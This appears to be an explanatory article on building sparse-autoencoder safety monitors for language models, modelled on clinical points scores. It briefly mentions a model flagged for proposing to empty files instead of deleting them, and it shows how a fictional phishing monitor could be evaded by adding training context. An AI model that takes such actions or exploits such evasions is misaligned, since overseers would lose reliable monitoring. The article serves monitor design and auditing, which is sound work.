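# Sparse feature-based safety monitors: building, checking and auditing them with lessons from clinical risk scores

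## Sparse monitors and clinical risk scores

A sparse monitor is a small classifier that flags misuse or unsafe behaviour of an AI system by adding up a handful of weighted signals from inside the system's language model. A clinical risk score is a short list of facts about a patient, each worth a few points, and a doctor converts the total into a probability of, for example, stroke or cancer. Mathematically, the two are nearly the same, since each is a weighted sum with very few terms. Doctors have relied on such scores since at least the 1950s, long enough for the weaknesses to show, so anyone planning to rely on a sparse monitor has reason to study how the scores have performed.

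### From activations to a sparse monitor

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations. Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, has 42 layers, and each list has 3,584 numbers. The model computes these activations anyway to predict the next token, so a monitor that reads them needs almost no extra computation to get its input. A second language model could read every conversation instead, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) warn in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this could double the cost of the service if the second model is as capable as the first.

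The simplest monitor of this kind is a dense probe. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, set it out in its usual form. Average the activations over all tokens of a prompt to get one vector $z$ with $D$ entries, then compute

$$s = w_0 + w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_D z_D$$

and pass $s$ through the logistic function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result is an estimate of the probability that the prompt is harmful. Training means choosing the weights so that these estimates fit the labels on a set of example prompts. When the estimate for a new prompt exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the request or sends it for review.

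For Gemma that sum has 3,584 weights, and an auditor learns very little from reading them. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) explains that a single entry in an activation vector rarely corresponds to a recognisable concept.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get around this. An SAE is a second, much smaller network that rewrites the activations in a longer vocabulary, with only a few entries in use at any one time. It has an encoder, which turns the activation vector $x$ into a vector of features $f$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activations from those features. *Mood Matters* (2026) gives the equations as

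$$f = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $\phi$ is a simple function that leaves most entries at zero. The vector $f$ is far longer than $x$. One common SAE for Gemma-2-9B has about 16,000 features, and this whole set is the SAE's dictionary. Training penalises two things at once: the gap between $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and the number of features that are active. The encoder has to describe each token with a few features out of thousands, and researchers hope that each of those few stands for something a person can name.

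A sparse feature often has a clear meaning. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) found features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet for unsafe code, deception, sycophancy and power-seeking, and checked some of them by turning the feature up and watching the model's output change. But a given feature is not guaranteed to have a clear meaning. The short labels in public catalogues are usually machine-written, and Spanioli and David call them sometimes vague and occasionally wrong.

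A sparse monitor puts a few of these features into the same sum as before:

$$p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j\, a_j\Big)$$

Here $S$ is a small set of features and $a_j$ is a single number for feature $j$ over the whole text, often the feature's highest activation on any token. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a simple example. It trains a monitor on 900 harmful and 900 benign prompts, with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero, then sets the threshold to flag at most 5% of benign prompts.

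Keeping $S$ small limits the number of activations to examine and helps exclude irrelevant features. Anthropic's interpretability team reports on its Transformer Circuits Thread that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and that many of the features are "boring", meaning they track syntax or particular words and have no bearing on safety.

### Risk scores

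*FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong et al., 2022) defines risk scores as sparse linear models with integer coefficients that predict risks. A famous example is CHADS₂, which estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Heart failure | 1 |
| Hypertension (high blood pressure) | 1 |
| Age 75 or over | 1 |
| Diabetes | 1 |
| Past stroke | 2 |

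The name CHADS2 lists every input to the score and includes the 2 points for stroke. A 78-year-old with high blood pressure and an earlier stroke has 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points out of a possible 6. If the stroke turns out to have been a misdiagnosis, anyone can correct the total to 2 by hand. The simple arithmetic also makes errors in the inputs easy to catch.

Risk scores are about a century old and began outside medicine. Liu and colleagues trace them to the criminologist Ernest Burgess, who gave prisoners between 0 and 21 points based on their criminal history and demographics, and used the total to estimate their chance of succeeding on parole. The Apgar score for newborns followed in 1952. For most of this time, either experts chose the points from experience and checked them against data afterwards, or a statistician picked the variables by hand, fitted a logistic regression and rounded the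 weights. Liu and colleagues consider both methods unreliable and propose searching for good whole-number points directly in the data.

One of the scores they produced this way estimates the risk that a breast lesion is malignant. An irregular shape is worth 4 points, an oval shape −2, a spiculated (spiky) margin 2, a circumscribed (sharply bounded) margin −5, and age 60 or over 3. To turn the total into a probability they use

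$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{total} + w_0)/m}}$$

which is the logistic function again, with a constant $w_0$ and a scale $m$ that the fitting procedure chooses. The user never sees this formula, only a table. A total of 2 means a 50% risk in this score, 3 means 57.6% and 4 means 64.8%, so each extra point multiplies the odds of malignancy by about 1.36.

A sparse monitor has the same form as a clinical risk score if we record only whether each SAE feature is active, round its weight to a whole number, and print the weights in a table. A feature with a label like "instructions for breaking into a computer" then takes the place of a finding like "spiculated margin". The inputs themselves are less alike. High blood pressure exists whether or not anyone computes a CHADS₂ score, and a doctor can measure it with a cuff. A feature exists only inside one SAE for one model, and its label is a guess,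 usually made by a machine, about what it responds to.

### Four measures

Four terms come up whenever people judge either kind of model.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The breast-lesion score has an AUROC of 0.853 on patients whose data were not used to fit it. AUROC measures only ranking, so a score that gave every malignant lesion a 2% risk and every benign one a 1% risk would have a perfect AUROC but be dangerous to act on.

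That score lacks calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the event happens. For example, about 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% should have the disease. Liu and colleagues point out that a model built only to answer yes or no generally cannot be calibrated well, because its designers tuned it for a single decision point.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a classifier flags. Developers sometimes accept a high rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that Fable 5.1's classifiers will keep blocking some benign uses because the company wanted a wider safety margin around the model's hacking abilities.

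Prevalence is the share of all cases that are truly positive, and it misleads intuition more than the other three. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor catches every harmful request with a false-positive rate of 1%. Out of a million requests, it raises 100 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. This problem doesn't show up in the sets researchers usually use to fit and test monitors, because half the examples are harmful, as with the 1,800 prompts in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*.

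### What has gone wrong with risk scores

The oldest argument about risk scores is over how much accuracy they lose by being simple. Liu and colleagues hold that a model of this additive form can be as accurate as the best machine learning models if each variable is first cut into yes-or-no items. But they concede that the traditional shortcut, shrinking the weights until few remain and then rounding them, makes predictions clearly worse. Their evidence also comes from tables whose columns people had chosen for their meaning. A monitor builder who must pick five features out of 16,000 machine-learned ones may do better or worse.

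A less familiar problem is that there is rarely one best score. From the same patients, Liu and colleagues derived a second breast-lesion score that drops the item for oval shape and adds a point for age 45 or over. Its AUROC on new patients is 0.859, which makes it as good as the original. But the two scores can disagree about a patient. A 62-year-old with an oval lesion and none of the other listed signs gets 3 − 2 = 1 point on the original score, a risk of 42.4%. On the alternative, the same patient gets 3 points for being over 60 and 1 for being over 45, a risk of 57.9%. If a clinic treats everyone above 50%, this patient's treatment depends on which score the clinic uses.

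Both cards belong to what statisticians call a Rashomon set, which is the set of all models of a given kind whose error is within a chosen margin of that of the best one, or of some reference model. When models in the set give different answers on the same case, this is called predictive multiplicity. The choice among them can matter for whole groups as well as individuals. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) describes a way to search such a set for the score that most favours one group over another.

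A probability can also be accurate for the population it was fitted on but wrong for others. The breast-lesion score comes from patients who had a biopsy, so a doctor was already worried about them. At an ordinary screening clinic, a much smaller share of lesions are malignant, and a total of 2 points would almost certainly mean a risk well below 50%. The card has no warning about this. Probabilities can also become inaccurate as medicine and patients change over time. The same can happen to a monitor when it is used with a new group of users, when attackers adopt a new style of attack, or when the underlying model is updated. Kramár and colleagues found that probes fitted on short prompts do badly on long ones.

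### What developers have deployed

The largest known deployments use probes on raw activations. Anthropic runs a linear probe over all traffic as the first stage of its defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), and passes anything suspicious to stronger classifiers. Google has put probes for detecting cyber-attacks into user-facing versions of Gemini. As far as their descriptions show, neither company uses SAE features in these systems.

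Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a monitor that the interpretability company built with Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. The monitor finds personal data, such as names and addresses, in messages to Rakuten's AI agents so that Rakuten can filter it out. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, runs alongside the main model and processes each message. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns the small model's activations into 32,768 features, and a classifier uses them to label each token. Goodfire calls this the first known enterprise use of SAEs for guardrails. The classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The team also tried logistic regression, the method most similar to a risk score, but the random forest performed better.

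Anthropic also uses SAE features to find training transcripts worth reading, which is quite different from using them in a points table. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on one of the company's system cards, an automated pipeline searches the transcripts and flags those where a feature's activation is in the top 1%. In one case, a feature for guilt and shame was active while the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them.

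As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published, let alone deployed, a monitor with a few SAE features, whole-number points and a table of probabilities. Spanioli and David describe the typical classifier on SAE features as a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The penalty makes the classifier sparse, but such probes still used 265 features on average in their comparison. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists several other classifiers, including hallucination detectors and automated judges, and notes that they all take the full set of features as input.

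A few published systems come close to a sparse monitor that works like a clinical risk score. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds up about 32 SAE features, weighting each by how well it separates safe from unsafe examples, and stops the model mid-sentence when the sum passes a threshold. This is a true sparse monitor, but it uses decimal weights and gives no probabilities. The toxicity detector in *Qwen-Scope* (2026) is simpler. It flags a text if any of up to ten features is active anywhere in it, which could be read as a score with one point per feature and a threshold of one point. *G-CARB* (2026) prints a table of fixed weights for the actions of AI agents, with 0.25 for sending something to an outside destination and 0.52 if private data can reach that destination. It looks very much like a clinical score, except that its items come from the record of what the agent did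 rather than from inside the model.

The closest method to a points-style monitor is one of the constructions in *GateWatch*. Spanioli and David fit a logistic classifier to binary SAE features, then multiply the weights by a common factor and round them to integers, which produces a points score. They then convert the score into a circuit of logic gates and prune it to a few gates. Before pruning, the circuit gives exactly the same answers as the integer sum, so its accuracy is the best available indication of how well a points-style monitor can perform. It averaged 79.17% over 24 tasks, against 81.66% for a probe that could use all 16,384 features. But the unpruned circuits averaged 6,157 gates, which suggests sums far too long for an index card. The tasks were also benchmark exercises such as detecting spam and clickbait, with no live traffic and no table of probabilities. Much of the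 evidence for or against a points-style monitor therefore has to come from dense probes, larger SAE classifiers and clinical scores.

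## Fitting a sparse monitor and writing it as a points table

Suppose a company wants to build a points-style monitor that flags requests for help with phishing, which means tricking people into giving up passwords by posing as someone they trust. The monitor and all its numbers are fictional. Its builder has to collect labelled requests, turn each one into a row of SAE features, cut thousands of features down to a shortlist, and search the shortlist for a handful that work well together with whole-number points.

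### Labelled examples

The builder first needs requests that people have marked as harmful or harmless, and the harmless ones take more thought to choose. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, explain why with a classifier for politicians' names. The classifier can do well by detecting people of any kind if the other examples are random words, or by detecting anything political if they are all names of non-politicians. A phishing monitor trained against recipes and homework questions could also do well just by detecting emails. Its harmless examples should include requests for genuine bank letters and staff security exercises, and questions from people who want to know if a message they received is a scam.

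Harmful examples are usually scarce. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained spam classifiers on 1 to 10 spam emails and either an equal number of ordinary emails or 1,750. Using 1,750 raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 for the five best classifiers, but this advantage disappeared with 50 to 150 spam emails. Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write extra spam. Doubling the spam this way helped about as much as doubling the real examples, but multiplying it by 10 or 20 made the classifiers worse, probably because they began to learn the language model's style.

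Their SAE classifier kept 1,024 features, and chance affects a monitor with five features more. Suppose a builder has 20 harmful examples and 16,384 features, all of them irrelevant and each active on a random 10% of texts. About one of those features will still be active on 9 or more of the 20 harmful examples, and it will look like a very good phishing detector. A few hundred examples make such coincidences much less likely, and may be enough for an easy target. *Qwen-Scope* cut its 4,000 labelled examples for finding toxicity features to a tenth and kept about 99% of the performance.

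The builder has to keep some examples out of the fitting to test the result on. Phishing emails often follow templates, so near-copies can end up in both the fitting and test sets and make the test too easy. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this by grouping exact and near duplicates before splitting the data.

### Layer, dictionary and pooling

A middle layer is a sensible default. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got their best dense probes from layer 20 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, compared early, middle and late layers for detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text, and the middle ones usually did slightly better. *Qwen-Scope* gives a way to choose a layer without building and testing a monitor at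 every one. The method finds the feature in each layer whose frequency differs most between harmful and harmless texts, then picks the layer where that difference is largest. That layer was usually the best one or close to it.

When choosing a dictionary, a builder may have to give up some accuracy to get a monitor that anyone can read. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a dictionary's width, meaning its total number of features, hardly mattered, but that it helped to have more features active on each token, a number called the SAE's L0. Tyagi and Heimersheim saw the same pattern when a dictionary of 262,000 features with an L0 of 259 did worse than one of 16,384 with an L0 of 408. But people hope that SAE features are readable precisely because so few are active at once. Available labels also limit the choice. When Kantamneni and colleagues needed features with published descriptions,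 they used a dictionary with an L0 of only 114 because it had them.

The SAE produces separate features for each token, but the monitor needs one value per feature for the whole request. One option is to use only the last token, on the theory that by then the language model has processed everything before it. However, this can make the monitor rely on trivial differences between texts. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature with an AUROC of 0.82 that responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human ones in a space.

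The usual alternative is max pooling, which takes each feature's highest activation on any token. On 60 datasets, SAE classifiers beat the best dense probe 2.2% of the time when they used the last token and 19.6% of the time with max pooling. The latter figure fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues also let the dense probes use every token, with a learned weight for each one. *AbsTopK* (2025) found that averaging over tokens worked slightly better than max pooling on 35 tasks.

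The maximum still seems the natural choice for a points table, because a reader can understand it as whether the feature is active anywhere in the request. However, false activations become more likely as requests get longer. If a feature is wrongly active on one token in 10,000, independently of the other tokens, it will be wrongly active somewhere in about 2% of requests with 200 tokens, but in 63% of requests with 10,000 tokens. A builder who expects long requests therefore needs long ones in the training data too.

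### On/off features and the shortlist

Each item in a points table is either present or absent, so the builder has to turn activations into yes-or-no values. *Qwen-Scope* counts a feature as present if its activation is above zero on any token. Gallifant and colleagues add up a feature's activations over all tokens and count it as present if the sum is above 1. Their on/off features beat a dense probe, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues found no significant benefit from switching to on/off features. The two results are hard to compare, partly because Gallifant's dense probe used only the last token while the SAE features came from all tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, concludes that settling the question would require a study that uses the same model, layer, data split and tuning budget for every method. Neither team found that on/off features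 greatly reduced accuracy, though both used far more than five features.

A builder can keep some information about a feature's strength by giving it two thresholds. "Urgency above 0" and "urgency above 20" are then separate items, much as the second breast-lesion score had separate points for being over 45 and over 60.

Next comes the shortlist. The standard method ranks each feature $j$ by the difference between its average value in the harmful examples $T_1$ and in the harmless examples $T_0$:

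$$d_j = \left|\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{i \in T_1} z_{ij} \;-\; \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{i \in T_0} z_{ij}\right|$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ in example $i$. With on/off features, $d_j$ is the difference between two percentages. If urgency is present in 60% of phishing requests and 15% of harmless ones, $d_j$ is 0.45. Raw activations, unlike on/off features, can differ in scale, and Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that the formula then favours features with larger scales. Correcting for scale helps when the classifier has fewer than 32 features.

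The formula uses an absolute value because a points table needs items that lower the total as well as items that raise it. *Qwen-Scope* leaves the absolute value out and keeps only the features that are more common in toxic text, which suits its rule of flagging any text with at least one of them.

The shortlist should also be long, because the formula scores each feature separately. For example, a feature for security training might be present in 4% of harmless requests and 1% of harmful ones. The difference of 0.03 would rank it low, but among requests that mention login details, it might pick out most of the harmless ones. It is therefore safer to keep a few hundred features and leave the final choice to the fitting step. Gurnee and colleagues took this approach with individual neurons. They filtered by difference in means and then searched for the best small set. Filtering from 16,384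 features to 200 reduces the number of possible five-feature sets from about $10^{19}$ to about 2.5 billion.

### Why shrinking and rounding gives poor scores

The usual way to push most weights to zero is to fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which adds $\lambda \sum_j |w_j|$ to the quantity that the fit minimises. The penalty also shrinks the weights that remain. Getting from hundreds of features to five takes a very large $\lambda$, which leaves the five remaining weights much smaller than the data justify. The predicted probabilities then bunch together, so an obvious phishing request looks only somewhat riskier than a doubtful one.

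Rounding makes this worse. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model whose L1 weights begin 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Rounded to the nearest whole number, these become 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Half of the listed features are gone, and the first now counts the same as the second, although its weight was 67% larger. Multiplying the weights by a constant before rounding helps. If the constant makes the largest weight 5, the rounded weights are 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, which is much closer to the original proportions. But there are infinitely many possible constants, and none of them undoes the shrinkage.

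Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, raise a more practical objection to building scores through a series of shortcuts like this. When a score performs poorly, the builder can't tell whether the shortcuts caused this or whether no score that short could have done better.

### RiskSLIM

Ustun and Rudin's answer is RiskSLIM, a method that searches directly for the best score with whole-number points. It solves

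$$\min_{w} \;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\!\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w_0 + w \cdot x_i)}\right) + C_0 \lVert w \rVert_0 \qquad \text{with } w_j \in \{-5, \dots, 5\}$$

where $x_i$ is the row of features for example $i$, and $y_i$ is +1 for a harmful example and −1 for a harmless one. The first term is the logistic loss, which is large when the score gives a low probability to what really happened. The second is an L0 penalty: $\lVert w \rVert_0$ is the number of features with any points at all, and each one costs $C_0$. A feature with 5 points costs no more than a feature with 1 point, so the penalty does not shrink the weights. There is nothing left to round either, since the search considers only whole numbers.

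The number of possible scores makes the search difficult. RiskSLIM replaces the curved loss with a set of flat planes that touch it from below and take much less computation. It then splits the possible scores into regions and works out the lowest loss that each region could contain. If that loss is higher than the loss of the best score found so far, it discards the region. When no regions remain, this proves that no better score exists for the training data and the chosen limits.

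This proof resolves the complaint about shortcuts, because if a score is poor but provably the best one within the limits, the limits were too tight. The builder can also add rules. For the phishing monitor, one rule might forbid positive points for a security-training feature, and another might allow only one of two nearly identical urgency features.

But RiskSLIM is slow. On an artificial dataset with 50,000 examples and only 20 features, it took 9 minutes to get within 10% of the best possible result and almost four hours to find the best score. When Liu and colleagues gave it 15 minutes on a loan dataset with 1,917 columns, it could not finish any score with more than one feature.

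### FasterRisk

FasterRisk, the method Liu and colleagues developed, gives up the proof of optimality in return for speed. It also adds a multiplier $m$ to the problem:

$$\min_{w,\,w_0,\,m} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\!\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot x_i + w_0)/m}\right) \qquad \text{with } \lVert w \rVert_0 \le k,\;\; w_j \in \{-5,\dots,5\},\;\; w_0 \text{ whole},\;\; m > 0$$

The builder sets $k$, the largest number of features allowed. How much a small $k$ reduces accuracy is a separate question. Dividing by $m$ means the points only have to be in the right proportion to one another. Without this division, each extra point would always multiply the odds by 2.72.

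The search begins with decimal weights. It tries every feature on its own, finds the best weight for each, and keeps the ten best features. It then tries adding every other feature to each of these, refits all the weights, and again keeps the ten best combinations, repeating until the combinations have $k$ features. This procedure is called a beam search. Keeping ten combinations, instead of only adding the single best feature each time, lets it recover from an early mistake. It would probably find the security-training feature, which is almost useless alone but valuable once "asks for login details" is in the score. It could miss two features that help only as a pair.

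FasterRisk then looks for alternatives by replacing one feature in the best combination and refitting. It keeps the new version if its loss is at most 30% higher. By default, it tries up to 50 replacements for each feature. The builder can then choose from a pool of different scores that perform about equally well.

The weights become whole numbers only at the end. Suppose the search gave the phishing monitor weights of 2.56, 2.05, 1.38, −1.94 and −1.30, with an intercept of −2.70. Plain rounding gives 3, 2, 1, −2 and −1, so the second feature counts twice as much as the third, although its weight is only about 1.5 times as large. FasterRisk instead tries multiplying the weights and intercept by 20 different numbers before rounding. Here the multipliers range from 1 to about 1.95, which brings the largest weight to the limit of 5. At 1.5, the weights become 3.84, 3.08, 2.07, −2.91 and −1.95,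 and the intercept −4.05. These are all close to whole numbers, so rounding changes them little.

When the weights don't round as neatly, the order of rounding matters. FasterRisk rounds one weight at a time, up or down, making whichever choice keeps a bound on the added loss smallest. Later choices can therefore offset earlier ones. If rounding one weight up has made the totals too high, FasterRisk may round the next one down even though its nearest whole number is above it.

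Liu and colleagues compared FasterRisk with RiskSLIM and with several methods that shrink and then round, and FasterRisk generally had the highest AUROC. It beat RiskSLIM in almost every case even when they let RiskSLIM run for an hour, largely because the multiplier gives FasterRisk a larger set of possible scores to search. The free FasterRisk software needs little more than a table of features, a list of labels and a value for $k$, and it prints the finished score as a card.

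Newer methods build points scores from boosted decision trees, which can capture effects that a weighted sum misses. *SHAPoint* (2025) reports accuracy similar to or better than FasterRisk's in most comparisons, with much faster training. The method in *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) needed 60% fewer rules on average for classification than AutoScore, an older tool. But AutoScore is a weak baseline. Liu and colleagues left it out of their main charts because some of its results were poor enough to distort the scale.

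### Tens of thousands of candidates

Computing time is probably not the main obstacle to running FasterRisk on SAE features. The largest dataset in the FasterRisk experiments had 20,000 rows and 2,024 columns, or about 40 million entries, and FasterRisk finished in under two minutes. A small SAE dictionary of 16,384 features has eight times as many columns, but with 1,800 prompts the table has only about 29 million entries. Most of the extra work for a wider table is checking more columns in parallel.

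The quality of the solution is a bigger worry. *Fast Sparse Classification for Generalized Linear and Additive Models* (2022) warns that fast search methods can get stuck on suboptimal solutions when features are numerous or strongly correlated. An SAE dictionary may well have both problems, for example if several urgency features are active on much the same texts. FasterRisk did well on datasets with correlated columns, but those columns were mostly different cut-offs for a few variables such as age, so the results are a limited guide to how it would perform on SAE features.

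Other methods can handle the full width. *Learning Sparse Classifiers* (Dedieu and Hazimeh, 2020) describes an exact algorithm that handles about 50,000 features in a few minutes, and approximate ones that handle about a million. These produce decimal weights, so the builder would still have to scale and round them. The simplest plan is to run FasterRisk on a shortlist of a few hundred features, then repeat with a shortlist twice as long. If the score changes a lot, the first shortlist was too short or the data don't determine which features are best.

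### The finished table

Here is the fictional phishing monitor as a points table. Each item counts if its SAE feature is active anywhere in the request.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Asks for login details | +4 |
| Impersonates an institution | +3 |
| Urgency | +2 |
| Security-training context | −3 |
| Asks for defensive advice | −2 |

With the intercept of −4 and the multiplier of 1.5, the probability is

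$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{total} - 4)/1.5}}$$

| Total | −3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.9% | 6.5% | 20.9% | 50.0% | 66.1% | 79.1% | 88.1% | 96.6% |

Each extra point nearly doubles the odds that a request is harmful. The percentages are accurate only if harmful requests are as common in real traffic as in the training data. That is rarely true, so the percentages need correcting before anyone relies on them.

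A reader can find serious faults in this monitor without a computer. If a worried customer pastes in an urgent message from "the bank" requesting a password and asks whether it is real, the request scores 4 + 3 + 2 − 2 = 7, so the monitor gives an 88% risk to someone trying to avoid being phished. An attacker who wants to write the same message can lower the total from 9 to 4, and the risk from 97% to 50%, by claiming that it is for a training course and adding a question about how staff should defend themselves. The table also has no item for malicious links or attachments, so a phishing email that relies on them might score no points for them.

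Nobody can check by hand whether an item should have counted. Finding out whether "asks for login details" is active requires running the language model and then the SAE's encoder. For each item, at each token, the encoder multiplies 3,584 activations by 3,584 weights, adds up the results, and compares the sum with a cut-off. Five items therefore use 17,920 weights, five times as many as the dense probe that the table was meant to replace.

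Errors in a feature or its label don't show up in the arithmetic. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a feature that detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations because the feature was not active on the French phrase. If the login-details feature had the same flaw, a phishing request in French would lose 4 points, and the total would still add up correctly. Another feature identified Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989, but its machine-written label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". An auditor who trusted that label would probably have removed one of the most accurate items from the table.

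## Measuring how much accuracy sparsity costs

The fictional phishing table keeps five features out of thousands and rounds their weights to whole numbers. Both steps discard information, and the SAE had already lost some. The builder therefore needs to know how many more mistakes the table makes than the dense probe it would replace. Statisticians have long argued over the same question in medicine, and one side holds that simpler models are usually almost as accurate.

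### The dispute over simple clinical models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that a model must give up accuracy to be interpretable. The claim is mainly about tables whose columns are meaningful features, such as age or number of past crimes. Rudin argues that neural networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better than logistic regression on such data once the columns are well prepared.

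One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 inputs, yet a model with three rules about age and past crimes is equally accurate. With that many inputs, if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

Another example comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. The team gained far more by reading its models to find and fix problems in the data. In the end, its most accurate models were sparse. Rudin concludes that readability can increase accuracy.

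Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) offer an explanation in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*. The larger a dataset's Rashomon set, the more likely it is to include a simple model. Nobody can list the whole set for a typical problem, but it is probably large if very different methods all reach about the same accuracy.

Systematic comparisons give this view partial support. Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 clinical studies with 282 comparisons between logistic regression and machine learning. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, they found no difference on average. Machine learning did better on average in the other 137, where flaws in the study design could have distorted the result.

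But simple models are less accurate in some cases, which averages can obscure. Churpek and colleagues (2016) used records from about 270,000 hospital patients to predict who would deteriorate on the ward. A random forest had an AUROC of 0.80, and a plain logistic regression had 0.74. Letting the regression use curved effects, so that both very low and very high blood pressure could count as dangerous, raised its AUROC to 0.77 and closed half the gap. The points score that many hospitals used at the time, which doctors could add up by hand, had the lowest AUROC of the four, at 0.70.

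### Dense probes against SAE features

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest test of the same question for monitors. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or deciding whether one sentence logically follows from another. For each task they trained five standard kinds of classifier on raw activations, picked the one with the best AUROC on validation data, and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. They then repeated the process with SAE probes of 16 and 128 features added to the options. This imitates real use, where a builder has to choose a method before seeing how it performs on new cases.

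An SAE probe looked best and was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test AUROC fell slightly. Nothing changed on the other 99 tasks, so choosing the SAE probe must have lowered test AUROC on average across those 14.

The lead researchers, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, later wrote that they had expected dense probes to win when data was plentiful, because features lose some information in the activations. They had hoped that features would help when data was poor. So the team cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and mislabeled up to half of the training examples. SAE probes did not beat dense probes on average under any of these conditions.

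Several teams have reported better results for SAE features, but often in comparison with a dense probe that read only the last token. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested probes for harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and positive film reviews, using GPT-4o and a dictionary of about 512,000 features. Probes on each feature's highest activation generally beat a dense probe on the last token, although they did worse on film reviews when training examples were scarce. They also tried adding a question to the end of the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and then reading the last token. With the added question, the dense probe matched the SAE probe, or beat it when training data was scarce, but this required extra computation.

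Gallifant and colleagues made a similar comparison on toxic texts in several languages. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a classifier catches most real cases and most of the cases it flags are real. With all SAE features, F1 was between 0.85 and 0.90, against 0.80 to 0.85 for a dense probe. Again, the dense probe used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues let dense probes use every token, the SAE probes won less than half as often as before, so these favourable results may come more from reading the whole text than from the features.

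### Unfamiliar attacks

A monitor will face attacks that were not in its training data. Many researchers expected sparse monitors to handle these attacks well, because a monitor that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 with probes for harmful requests. Their 4,046 training examples included four kinds of jailbreak. The 3,850 examples in the harder test came from other datasets and included two new jailbreaks, along with harmless requests that looked harmful.

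The dense probe had an AUROC above 0.999 on the harder test. Sparse probes were almost perfect on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority, citing these results and similar failures elsewhere.

Kantamneni and colleagues saw the same weakness on eight test sets they had altered, for example by translating sentences or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Dense probes usually performed better on these sets. Tillman and Mossing trained probes on English and tested them on other languages, and ran similar tests between conversations and single texts. In two of their four comparisons, SAE probes did worse on unfamiliar data than dense probes with the same accuracy on familiar data.

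### A suspicious benchmark result

The largest reported losses come from Rahman's *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* (2026). Its benchmark, SAEGuardBench, compares eight detection methods on six datasets and four models.

| Model | AUROC, dense probe | AUROC, SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
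| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

The Llama-3.1-8B classifier scored 0.477, which is worse than guessing, and builders should interpret this result cautiously. The score is close enough to 0.5 that the difference could be chance. The classifier may also have learned a pattern that indicated jailbreaks in the training data but harmless prompts in the test data, or there may have been a technical error, such as pairing the SAE with the wrong layer. Rahman's project page doesn't explain the score.

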